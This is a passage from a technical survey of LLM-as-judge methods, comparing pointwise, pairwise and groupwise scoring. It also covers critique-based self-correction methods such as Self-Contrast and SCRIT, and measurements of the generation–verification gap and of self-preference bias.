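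Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, found that quality scores saturated in TraceLift, a system in which one model writes a plan for solving a problem and a second model with frozen weights follows it. Half of the planner's reward depends on whether the result passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned the quality score from a written rubric, 573 of 600 plans (95.5%) received the maximum of 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the quality score had almost no influence on training.

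The resulting system solved 51.5% of the problems in four coding benchmarks, compared with 52.3% when only test results counted and 54.9% with a specially trained reward model. Since it failed almost half of them, it is unlikely that 95.5% of the plans deserved full marks.

The more successful reward model also scored each plan alone, but it was trained on comparisons. Its training data paired a good plan for each problem with versions containing a deliberate error, and part of the loss penalised it for scoring a flawed version above the good one. On new mathematics problems it scored the good version higher in 99.15% of pairs, although the types of error were the same as in training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports a smaller gain from a similar idea. Adding pairs built from the existing training items raised a pointwise judge's F1,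 a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 2.5 points.

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to pick the better one when it compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored four candidates per question but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs tied, and at least two candidates shared the top score in 99% of cases. The researchers then had a judge directly compare 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better by the study's reference standard. The judge chose a winner in 97.9% of them, with an overall accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the difference in quality was small to 94.1% where it was large.

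### Judging translations in groups

*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared pointwise and groupwise scoring of translations. In the groupwise format, the judge saw two to four translations of the same text, compared them in writing, ranked them and scored each one. In one example, the Chinese text offered a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 gave both "75% off" and "25% off" a 10 when it read them separately. When it read them together, it gave the wrong translation, "75% off", a 1 and the right one a 10.

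The table shows how often two judges put a pair of translations in the right order. For the difficult texts, which contain idioms, slang and technical terms, the right order puts an expert's translation above a weak model's. The last column gives the share of translations that received the highest possible score, as a range across seven data sets.

| Judge | Format | Average accuracy | Accuracy on difficult texts | Top scores |
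|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pointwise | 56.2% | 51.3% | 28–64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Groupwise | 70.1% | 88.9% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pointwise | 51.7% | 47.2% | 19–47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Groupwise | 67.7% | 81.8% | 3–13% |

A tie counts as an error if one translation is better, which helps explain how a capable model could score below 50% when choosing between two.

Yang, Cheng and colleagues then trained a small reward model of each kind and used both in GRPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the final translations out of 100, using a human translation as a reference.

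| Direction | Before GRPO | Pointwise reward | Groupwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| English to Chinese | 76.8 | 45.5 | 87.9 |
| English to seven other languages | 65.7 | 8.2 | 83.9 |

The pointwise reward soon neared its maximum, while the translation model increasingly wrote English when the task required another language. A groupwise judge can easily detect this error if at least one translation in the group is in the right language.

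The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of format, because each reward model learned from Gemini's scores in its own format, so the pointwise model also learned from more saturated labels. Scoring translations separately doesn't always lead to collapse. When the reward was BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares each translation with a human one, training gave 82.0 on the seven languages. Accurate ranking doesn't guarantee a good reward either. A reward model trained on preference pairs ranked translations almost as accurately as the groupwise model (62.1% against 64.4%), but training with it gave only 64.9.

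### Comparing a model's own answers

Showing a model several of its own answers is an older idea than these methods. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models whether one of their answers was true and recorded the probability they assigned to "True". In a variant, the prompt also listed five answers the model had generated to the same question. In one example, about the third president of the United States, the list contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, and the model has to judge whether James Monroe is the correct answer.

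The extra answers clearly improved the probabilities on short questions but helped less with code and worked mathematics, possibly because short answers are easier to count. A name that keeps recurring is more likely to be right, but two long solutions rarely match word for word. In this format, the model still grades a single answer in absolute terms, with the alternatives only as background.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models write 16 solutions to each problem and pick the best one without running code or being given the correct answer. In the pairwise version, the model rated two solutions at a time, each from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct.

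| Model and benchmark | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Lite (8 candidates) | 28.3% | 33.3% |

Taking the first candidate solved 26.3% of the real software faults that make up SWE-bench Lite. With 64 model calls in total for writing and judging, Qwen3-4B averaged about 33% on coding tasks when answers were judged one at a time (pointwise) and 45% when they were judged in pairs (pairwise).

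In one coding problem, Qwen3-4B judged 16 solutions separately and gave 12 of them a score of 10, although only 4 were correct. The program selected this way passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs. The pairwise method selected a faster, correct program.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to groups in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. Their method, SCORPIO, randomly divides 128 solutions into groups of four, has the model score the solutions in each group together, repeats this with new groups, and averages the scores. At its best, it was 2 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the best of the other methods on mathematics and puzzles, and about equal to them on code. The model made more lasting errors on code with groups of eight than with smaller groups, perhaps because it had too much to compare at once.

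They also explain why repeating the judgement eventually stops helping. Let *p* be the probability that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a correct one. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p)

where p² is the squared bias, or systematic error, and p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much the order changes between repeats. If *p* is 0.3, the bias term is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so most of the error is inconsistency, which averaging can reduce. If *p* is 0.9, the terms are 0.81 and 0.09, and averaging tends to make the judge more consistently wrong.

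Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with ever more computation, bias would make up 91–99% of the remaining error. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off on average 14.3 points below that of a perfect judge, which would pick a correct solution whenever there was one. The gap was 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it chose among eight attempts at computer tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, a perfect choice among five attempts would also raise the scores of newer models, by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

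Comparison isn't better for every task. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the pairwise and pointwise formats. Many models gave every reply the same pointwise score, which made their agreement with the reference labels zero. But Qwen 2.5 72B varied its pointwise scores for coherence, and they agreed better with the labels than its pairwise choices did (0.353 against 0.245, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

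### From comparisons to graded scores

Training methods and rankings often need a single score for each answer. The simplest score is the share of comparisons the answer wins, but this counts a narrow win the same as a clear one. Singh and colleagues therefore weight each comparison by the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum weight. Suppose an answer beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with a plain win rate of 0.5.

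A win rate also depends on the opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which many reward models use, corrects for this. It looks for the scores that make the recorded results most probable, by maximising

Σ log σ( r_winner − r_loser )

over all comparisons. Suppose a judge compares each pair of three answers 15 times. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. Scores of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C fit exactly, because σ(0.69) is 10/15 and σ(1.38) is 12/15. Even if the judge had never compared A with C, the other results would imply the same scores. An answer that wins every comparison would get an infinite score, so practical versions add a penalty for extreme values.

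No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each of these wins occurs in 10 out of 15 comparisons, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. Cycles also cause trouble when researchers save effort by comparing many systems with one fixed answer. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) notes that the ranking then depends on which answer they use, and concludes that choosing it well is as important as choosing the judge.

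### Order and the number of comparisons

A judge may favour an answer because of its position. In the PersEvalBench test, the judges saw every pair in both orders and chose the same response both times in 90.5% of cases, with an average accuracy of 89.0%. They were therefore right in both orders for about 84% of pairs and wrong in both for about 6%. Showing both orders reveals the unstable verdicts, but it requires twice as many judgments and doesn't reveal the pairs that a judge gets wrong both times.

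Verdicts can also change when the order stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average pointwise scores of two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. On many questions with almost equal scores, the winner of a direct comparison often changed between repeats.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs and 128 answers form 8,128, while one round of SCORPIO with 128 answers takes only 32 calls. Singh and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons with a Swiss-style tournament, which pairs answers with similar scores. For 16 answers, they use between 16 and 48 comparisons. On one coding benchmark, the tournament reached 76.3% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of about five problems out of 131. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairs gave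 more consistent rankings with the same amount of compute, probably because similar answers are harder to tell apart, although the tournament had less systematic error on code. It is therefore still unclear which method is better.

### When every candidate is bad

If the correct answer to the rice question is 450 g and the candidates are 500 g, 600 g and 900 g, a comparison may correctly rank 500 g first because it is closest. But neither its rank nor its Bradley–Terry score shows that 500 g is wrong, because both only describe how the answers compare with each other.

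Yang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their groupwise reward may give a high score to the best of several poor translations. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it would discard a shared low level anyway. The two formats differ, however, when all answers are equally unacceptable. Four pointwise scores of 1 produce no update, but a groupwise judge that looks for differences may reward the least bad answer.

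Models may also tend to pick an option even when none is right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and the models chose the new option too rarely, even after 20 worked examples. Those models are several generations old, but it is still useful to test whether a comparative judge can reject every answer in a set when none is acceptable.

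A separate pass mark can restore the missing standard, and so can including an answer of known quality among the candidates. If that answer is barely acceptable and its Bradley–Terry score is set to zero, a negative score for another answer means that the judge tends to prefer the barely acceptable one. A verified solution would work better for the rice question, because 500 g would then lose to 450 g even if it beat 600 g and 900 g.

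## Written critiques drawn from comparing answers

A judge may rank the 450 g answer to the rice question above the 500 g one without giving a reason. Revising the worse answer requires a critique that identifies the mistake, and comparing answers can help produce one.

### Learning from good and bad answers

In an early method, described in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) trained models on sequences that contained a worse and a better answer to the same question, each with a short verbal label. One sequence asks how to explain neural networks to a six-year-old, then gives a poor answer after the word "Bad" and an excellent one after the word "Good". The model learned to write the better answer with the worse one in its context. Because the two answers were often similar, the model could have learned simply to copy, so the researchers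 randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. After training, the label "Good" in the prompt was enough to request a good answer.

Human raters preferred the model's summaries to those of an RLHF-trained model in 45.3% of comparisons, preferred the RLHF model's summaries in 30.8%, and rated the rest as ties. The researchers wrote the feedback by filling in fixed templates according to human ratings. The feedback identified which answer was better but not why.

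In *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, Gao and Das (2024) prompted a model with the most and least popular replies to a question from an online forum. They had the model describe how the two differed, then answer a new question.

The clearest results come from asking GPT-4 to write a sentence containing five given words, which a program can check. It succeeded in 85.0% of 500 cases without examples and 90.0% with two ordinary examples. With one good and one bad example, it reached 92.3%, and adding its own analysis of them raised this to 94.3%. The analysis without the examples gave only 90.3%, so it didn't replace the examples it was based on. On the forum questions, bad examples written by the model worked about as well as unpopular human replies, but the good examples still came from people.

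### Why ordinary self-feedback fails

An analysis of forum replies describes a general preference, but to find the error in a particular answer, a model needs something to compare it with. Its own other attempts are the easiest to get.

In *Self-Contrast*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) first tested self-critique without comparing answers. They asked GPT-3.5 to evaluate and revise its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It corrected 48 of 317 wrong answers (15.1%) but turned 52 correct answers into wrong ones, so its accuracy hardly changed.

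The researchers then had the model evaluate each answer several times and checked the feedback by hand. For 46.7% of the wrong answers, the feedback was overconfident and called for no revision. For another 45.7%, it was inconsistent, with different objections in each evaluation.

Their figures also suggest that the model's main difficulty was finding the error. It identified the error accurately and consistently in only about 22 of the 317 wrong answers, and about 21 of these ended up correct.

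### Comparing a model's own attempts

Self-Contrast replaces the direct evaluation with a comparison in five steps:

1. The model writes several prompts for the question, usually four, each with a different role or way of thinking, and answers all of them.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar answers and keeps one from each group.
3. The model compares every pair of remaining answers. It states whether they differ, where they differ and what caused the difference.
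4. The model turns these differences into a checklist.
5. The model uses the checklist to revise all the answers until they agree.

For the rice question, the checklist might include working out the amount per person from the recipe. In an example from the paper, a Chinese sentence uses the verb for execution by shooting to say that someone has cancelled a plan. One attempt translated the verb as "shot to death" and another as "axed", so the checklist included looking for metaphors.

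The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of short word problems. Self-Contrast needed 7.8 model calls on average, so the fairest comparison is with a majority vote among eight answers.

| Model and test | Single answer | Ordinary reflection | Vote among eight | Self-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 76.6% | 75.8% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.9% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
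| Llama2-70B, GSM8K | 52.6% | 49.3% | 61.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 19.8% | 17.0% | 21.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-3.5, SVAMP | 79.8% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 89.0% |

A simple vote among answers achieves most of Self-Contrast's improvement over a single answer. The written comparison added another 0.9 to 4.4 points for the three larger models, but Llama2-7B did better with the vote, probably because it was too weak to follow the comparison instructions. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, so it can't be used for tasks such as translation. On translation, Self-Contrast raised GPT-3.5's BLEURT score from 69.1 to 70.7.

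When GPT-3.5 reflected on eight attempts without the structured comparison, it scored 75.8% on GSM8K, the same as with ordinary reflection. Leaving out the checklist lowered scores by 3.5 points in mathematics but only 0.1 in translation. When all attempts came from one prompt, the score was at most 81.8%, because the answers were sometimes too similar to reveal anything. The full method also reduced the number of correct answers that GPT-3.5 changed to wrong ones from 52 to 11.

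Zhang and colleagues tested the importance of differences directly on 200 GSM8K questions with prepared solutions:

| Solutions shown to the model | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|
| One wrong solution, no comparison | 70.1% |
| A correct and a wrong solution | 83.6% |
| Two wrong solutions with similar errors | 70.9% |
| Two wrong solutions with different errors | 75.5% |

Two wrong solutions can therefore help to correct each other, but only if they contain different errors. All four figures are far above the 15.1% that GPT-3.5 reached on its own wrong answers, probably because it could already solve many of these 200 questions, whereas its own wrong answers came from questions it had just failed.

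### Asking why one answer is better

A model can also be told which of two answers is better and asked to explain why. Rong, Yang and colleagues, in *Improving Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs through Strategic Comparisons* (2026), apply this idea to rewriting tasks, such as turning a positive film review into a negative one with as few changes as possible. Their method, Compare&Generate, shows the model its best version so far and its latest version, and states which is better. The model explains why and then writes a new version. The process stops after ten rounds, or earlier if five rounds pass without an improvement.

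The verdict comes from a two-part score, where lower is better. In the film review task, the model itself labels the sentiment of each version, and the version scores 0 if the label is the intended one and 1 if it isn't. A program then adds a tenth of the edit distance, which is the number of character changes divided by the length of the original. If both versions are equally bad, the model has to explain what is wrong with both. In one such case, it concluded that small changes would not reverse the sentiment.

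Rong and colleagues tested Compare&Generate against Self-Refine, in which a model writes feedback on one draft at a time, and OPRO, which shows the model earlier versions and their scores but doesn't ask for an explanation. Their overall measure, from 0 to 1, combines success at the task with preservation of the original content. Averaged over five data sets, GPT-3.5 reached 0.75 with Compare&Generate, 0.72 with OPRO and 0.66 with Self-Refine. OPRO and Compare&Generate used the same scores and ran for ten rounds, so choosing a pair and explaining the difference added only a little.

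*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar question to produce grading criteria. The prompt contains a preferred and a rejected answer, and the model proposes two to six specific, checkable criteria that the preferred answer meets better. For the rice answers, one criterion might be that every quantity must follow from the recipe. This criterion would also apply to other questions, unlike a critique of one answer.

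### Right verdict, wrong reason

A judge can choose the better answer and still explain the choice incorrectly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that write a comparison of two answers before choosing one. In one example, a judge correctly preferred an account of the French Revolution but praised its structure and called both accounts factually correct. A human reviewer had rejected the other account for its historical errors.

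When the judges chose correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed 26.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 33.6% of the time. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not sufficiently match those of a human critique, so some of these critiques may have been valid but different. Correct results very rarely came with flawed reasoning in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. A judge choosing between two options, by contrast, can guess correctly half the time.

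Wang and colleagues therefore trained judges with rewards for matching the human critique as well as for choosing the right answer. This improved the judges' choices more than rewarding the choice alone, but it required people to write critiques.

It takes less work to test whether the critique leads to a correct solution. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a model critiques a solution and corrects it, and only the corrected answer counts toward the score. When they had people check an older benchmark, the verdict was right for 81.3% of critiques, but about a third of those critiques were still of low quality. *RefCritic* (2025) uses the same test in training and rewards a critic both for judging correctly and for feedback that leads to a successful revision.

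### Approval without real checking

Even a careful step-by-step critique can miss an error if the critic doesn't know what a correct solution looks like. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem and finds that models often approve wrong solutions without really checking them, which it calls "rubber-stamping". *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model trained to critique its own reasoning marked only 4% of its answers as wrong when 27% were.

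The poor rice answer, which gives the two extra people 100 g each, shows how this can happen. A critic without a reference might write:

> The solution correctly notes that there are two more people. It then calculates 2 × 100 = 200 and 300 + 200 = 500. Both calculations are right, so the solution is correct.

This critique checks the arithmetic but not where the 100 g came from. With the correct solution in the prompt, the critic might write:

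> **Reference analysis:** The recipe gives each person the same amount, 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g. A likely mistake is to guess this amount instead of calculating it.
>
> **Critique of each step:** Counting two more people is correct. Giving each of them 100 g is wrong, because the recipe allows 75 g.
>
> **Conclusion:** The solution is incorrect. The first error is in step 2.
>
> **Correction:** Two more people at 75 g each need 150 g extra, so the total is 300 + 150 = 450 g.

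SCRIT (self-evolving critic), the method that Tang and colleagues propose, has four stages. The model first studies a reference solution to learn the key ideas and likely pitfalls. It then checks each step of the other solution and stops at the first error. Next, it states whether the solution is correct and where it first goes wrong. Finally, it writes a correction that keeps the original approach up to that point and completes it properly, so it can't just copy the reference. RLCSD also compares a solution with a reference, but it reads a probability for each token, whereas SCRIT produces an explanation.

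A reference can also change the judgement of much newer models. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5-Pro on a research problem, giving it a proof that human referees had rejected. The model partly recognised the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recommended major revisions and identified a substantial part of the proof as missing. This is only one case, but it resembles the rice example because the critic had looked at the right place and underestimated the problem.

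However, the reference has to be correct. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), official solutions reduced GPT-5.2's average marking error from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks. On one set of questions, several models had average errors of about 4–12% when given a correct solution or no solution, but 29–60% when given an incorrect one.

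### Training a critic to work without the reference

SCRIT uses the references only to write training examples. Tang and colleagues started with 452,000 mathematics problems and collected solutions from seven models. They kept problems that had at least one correct and one incorrect solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, then critiqued both correct and incorrect solutions, using a randomly chosen correct solution as the reference. The training data therefore included critiques that rightly approved a solution as well as critiques that found errors.

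Some critiques were still poor. The model sometimes approved every step until the last, which it rejected because the final answer differed from the reference. To remove such cases, the same model checked each correction without seeing the reference. A critique entered the training data only if the model found no error in the corresponding correction.

About 51% of the critiques passed the check, from 91.8% on GSM8K problems to 27.1% on olympiad problems, so difficult mathematics is underrepresented among those kept. The check also relies on the same kind of unaided judgement that tends to approve wrong solutions. It still helps, since leaving it out lowered the trained critic's score for finding errors by 3.0 points. It may help that the checker is given only the problem and the correction. In ProofCouncil, a critic given the history of earlier rounds accepted seven versions of an incomplete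 proof, while critics without that history rejected all of them.

Finally, Tang and colleagues trained the model on 170,000 examples, half of them with correct solutions. The input contained the problem and the solution but not the reference, so the model had to learn to find errors without it. The target was the step-by-step critique, conclusion and correction.

Tang and colleagues describe this as improvement without external supervision, and no person or stronger general model wrote the critiques. But the reference answers came from outside the critic. A specialised mathematics model produced them, and a separate reward model selected which to keep. People checked a sample of 100 selected answers and judged about 85% correct, so some of the references were probably wrong.

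### Direct critiques and injected errors

Tang and colleagues tested whether the reference was responsible for the improvement by training the same model on critiques produced in two other ways. In direct critique, the model judged a solution without a reference. In the injected-error method, it put a mistake into a correct solution and then critiqued the result, so the error was known in advance.

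The table shows how often the model reached the right answer after its critique, and how well it found the first wrong step. The second measure is an F1 score that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. It counts an error as found only if the model also corrects the solution.

| Source of the training critiques | Right answer after critique | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
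| No additional training | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Direct critique | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Injected errors | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Critique with a reference (SCRIT) | 58.3% | 45.1 |

With only 10,000 examples, SCRIT reached 56.8% and 40.2, higher than direct critique ever did. Adding more direct-critique examples soon stopped helping. Training on injected errors made the model worse at correcting solutions, apparently because the errors were too simple. They were mostly arithmetic slips or mix-ups between two variables, while errors in real solutions are more varied and subtle.

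### The smaller gain on the model's own solutions

The gains varied greatly depending on which solutions were critiqued. The table shows the share of correct answers after critique on the eight RealCritic tests. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, serves as a stronger critic of the same solutions.

| Solutions under review | Qwen2.5-72B | With SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
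| Half correct, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

Part of the difference is unavoidable because many of the model's own solutions are already right, so fewer can be improved. The wrong ones also come from problems the model has just failed to solve. Even o1-mini scored only 4.1 points above the original model on that model's own solutions, compared with 11.9 on the deliberately wrong ones.

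This doesn't explain the whole difference. SCRIT closed 87% of the gap to o1-mini on deliberately wrong solutions but only 29% on the model's own solutions. Almost all of the 1.2-point gain came from MMLU-STEM, a test of multiple-choice science questions, where the score rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. The average on the other seven tests rose from 62.0% to 62.2%.

A likely reason is that a model's critique and its solution draw on the same knowledge. If the model has learned a false rule, it will use the rule in its solution and accept it again when checking it. When it reads another model's solution, it may detect a mistake because it would have solved the problem differently. SCRIT's training data may have reinforced this difference, since the seven models that supplied solutions did not include the critic itself, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so it was not trained on its own typical mistakes.

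*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests another possible cause. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors from an outside source. But RealCritic inserts the model's own solution into the critique prompt as it would anyone else's, so this effect is probably weaker there.

The result also doesn't show that self-critique improved the model's answers. In RealCritic, o1-mini was the only model whose self-critique raised its accuracy above its first attempts. The original Qwen2.5-72B's 61.7% was therefore no better than its accuracy without any critique, and the trained critic's 62.9% may not be a real improvement over those first attempts. The large gain on deliberately wrong solutions is good evidence that SCRIT helps a model review the work of others, but little evidence of how well the model can review its own.

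### Changing only what is wrong

A critique can also improve the training pairs for a reward model by making the two answers more alike in length, format and tone. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a large teacher model repair the rejected answer instead of replacing it.

The teacher receives the question, the rejected answer and a good answer of its own. It explains why the rejected answer is worse and how to improve it, then rewrites it with as few edits as possible. In one example, the question is how to get the last element of a list L in Python. The rejected answer gives L[0], which returns the first element. The teacher changes this to L[-1] and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

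The correction in the rice example works the same way. The reference solution multiplies 75 g by six, which is a completely different approach from the poor answer's. The corrected version still adds portions for two extra people, as the poor answer does, but uses 75 g instead of 100 g for each. Only the wrong amount and the numbers that depend on it have changed, so a reward model that compares the corrected version with the poor answer can't learn to prefer one approach or writing style.

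Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as the teacher. Adding the repaired pairs raised its average accuracy on the first RewardBench from 72.7% to 76.8% with GPT-4o, and from 75.7% to 78.7% with Qwen3-14B.

Results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, suggest that the reward model came to rely less on style. In the benchmark's hard part, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. With GPT-4o as the teacher, accuracy on this part rose from 19.0% to 34.6%, while accuracy on the easy part, where style favours the better answer, fell from 90.9% to 79.8%. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy on the hard part rose by 5.0 points and accuracy on the easy part hardly changed. Since 34.6% is still worse than guessing, the preference for elaborate answers weakened but did not disappear.

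Nearly identical answers create a new problem because the reward model also learns from the size of the difference between the teacher's scores. When the teacher, Qwen3-14B, scored a rejected answer and its repaired version side by side, it often gave them the same or almost the same score. The researchers therefore showed it its earlier critique and the rejected answer's score before it scored the repaired version. This raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.8% to 78.7%. Without that information, the repaired pairs had added almost nothing on that benchmark.

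The anchor may also exaggerate the improvement, since the teacher scores its own new version with the information that it was meant to be better than the old one. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 3 points out of 10. This filter removes repairs the teacher scored as minor, but not those it overrated.

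## What a model's judgement of itself captures and misses

A model grading its own answer has no new information, but self-grading can still help because writing an answer rarely uses all the information the model has. For example, a model that answered 500 g to the rice question can divide by six to get 83 g per person and compare this with the 75 g in the recipe, a calculation the answer left out. But a model that misreads the recipe may misread it again when checking, which is a likely reason for SCRIT's small gain on the model's own solutions.

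### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgement adds to its answers. The model writes many answers to each question and judges every one, and the researchers discard those with poor verdicts. The generation–verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the remaining answers − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model answers the rice question 100 times, is right 40 times, and then approves 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 approved answers, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of all answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the model had approved half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero. A negative gap means the judgement is misleading.

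An accurate model has little room to improve, and its remaining mistakes tend to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which is the gain on each question divided by the largest possible gain. In the example, the relative gap is 20 / 60, or 33%.

One study collected 128 answers per question from Qwen, Llama and Yi models released in 2023 and 2024 that had not been trained to follow instructions. On mathematics, most of the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. With some methods of judging, the relative gain grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. Qwen-2 72B gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points from each of three methods: the probability of the word "Correct", a written score and a written yes-or-no verdict. It gained 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three, so the methods seem to draw on partly different knowledge.

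Two other tasks, Natural Questions (a set of factual questions) and sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid, gave very different results. For Natural Questions, the table shows the larger of two measured gaps.

| Model | Factual questions: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

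Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, since it only requires looking for repeated numbers. Yet only the largest models benefited. An easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out reliably. The factual questions require only recall, and a model that doesn't remember the answer usually can't recognise it either.

Later work qualifies this explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer, but the two abilities usually converged with enough training on a fact. A model can therefore be better at recognising facts than at producing them, mainly when it has seen those facts only a few times.

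The same pattern appeared in GPT-5.4. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If one fan remembers the right score and another a wrong one, and the model checks each separately, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time.

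These checks used scores that the researchers supplied. GPT-5.4 would probably be less able to reject a wrong score that it produced itself, because it had already assigned that score a high probability. The results therefore don't contradict the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues measured on models' own answers. Changing facts also cause problems. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

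Song and colleagues also had one model judge another's answers. The gap was larger with a more capable judge and smaller with a more capable answering model, whose mistakes were harder to find. In self-grading, a more capable model is a better judge, but its mistakes are also harder to find.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers over those of other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied it in news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* and found that it was stronger in models better at recognising their own text. But there is no verified answer to check a summary against, so a judge that prefers its own summary may have written the better one.

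In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and saw each pair in both orders. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

Much of the self-preference was deserved. In pairs of MATH500 answers where exactly one was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was rarely the wrong one. A model whose answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs can be right 96% of the time by always choosing its own, even if it can't tell the answers apart.

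This 86% could come from favouritism or from ignorance, since a model that got a problem wrong may not recognise the correct solution, whoever wrote it. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compare how likely a judge is to choose its own wrong answer over a correct one with how likely it is to choose another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer of 500 g over the correct 450 g with a probability of 60%, and another model's 600 g over 450 g with a probability of 55%. Only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference.

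Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference in earlier experiments exceeded this control. The researchers also repeated the summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 47–50% of the time, which was 18–23 points less often than they chose other models' inferior summaries. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by an extra 20 points on MATH500 and 19 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but it had given only 20 and 50 wrong answers on these tests.

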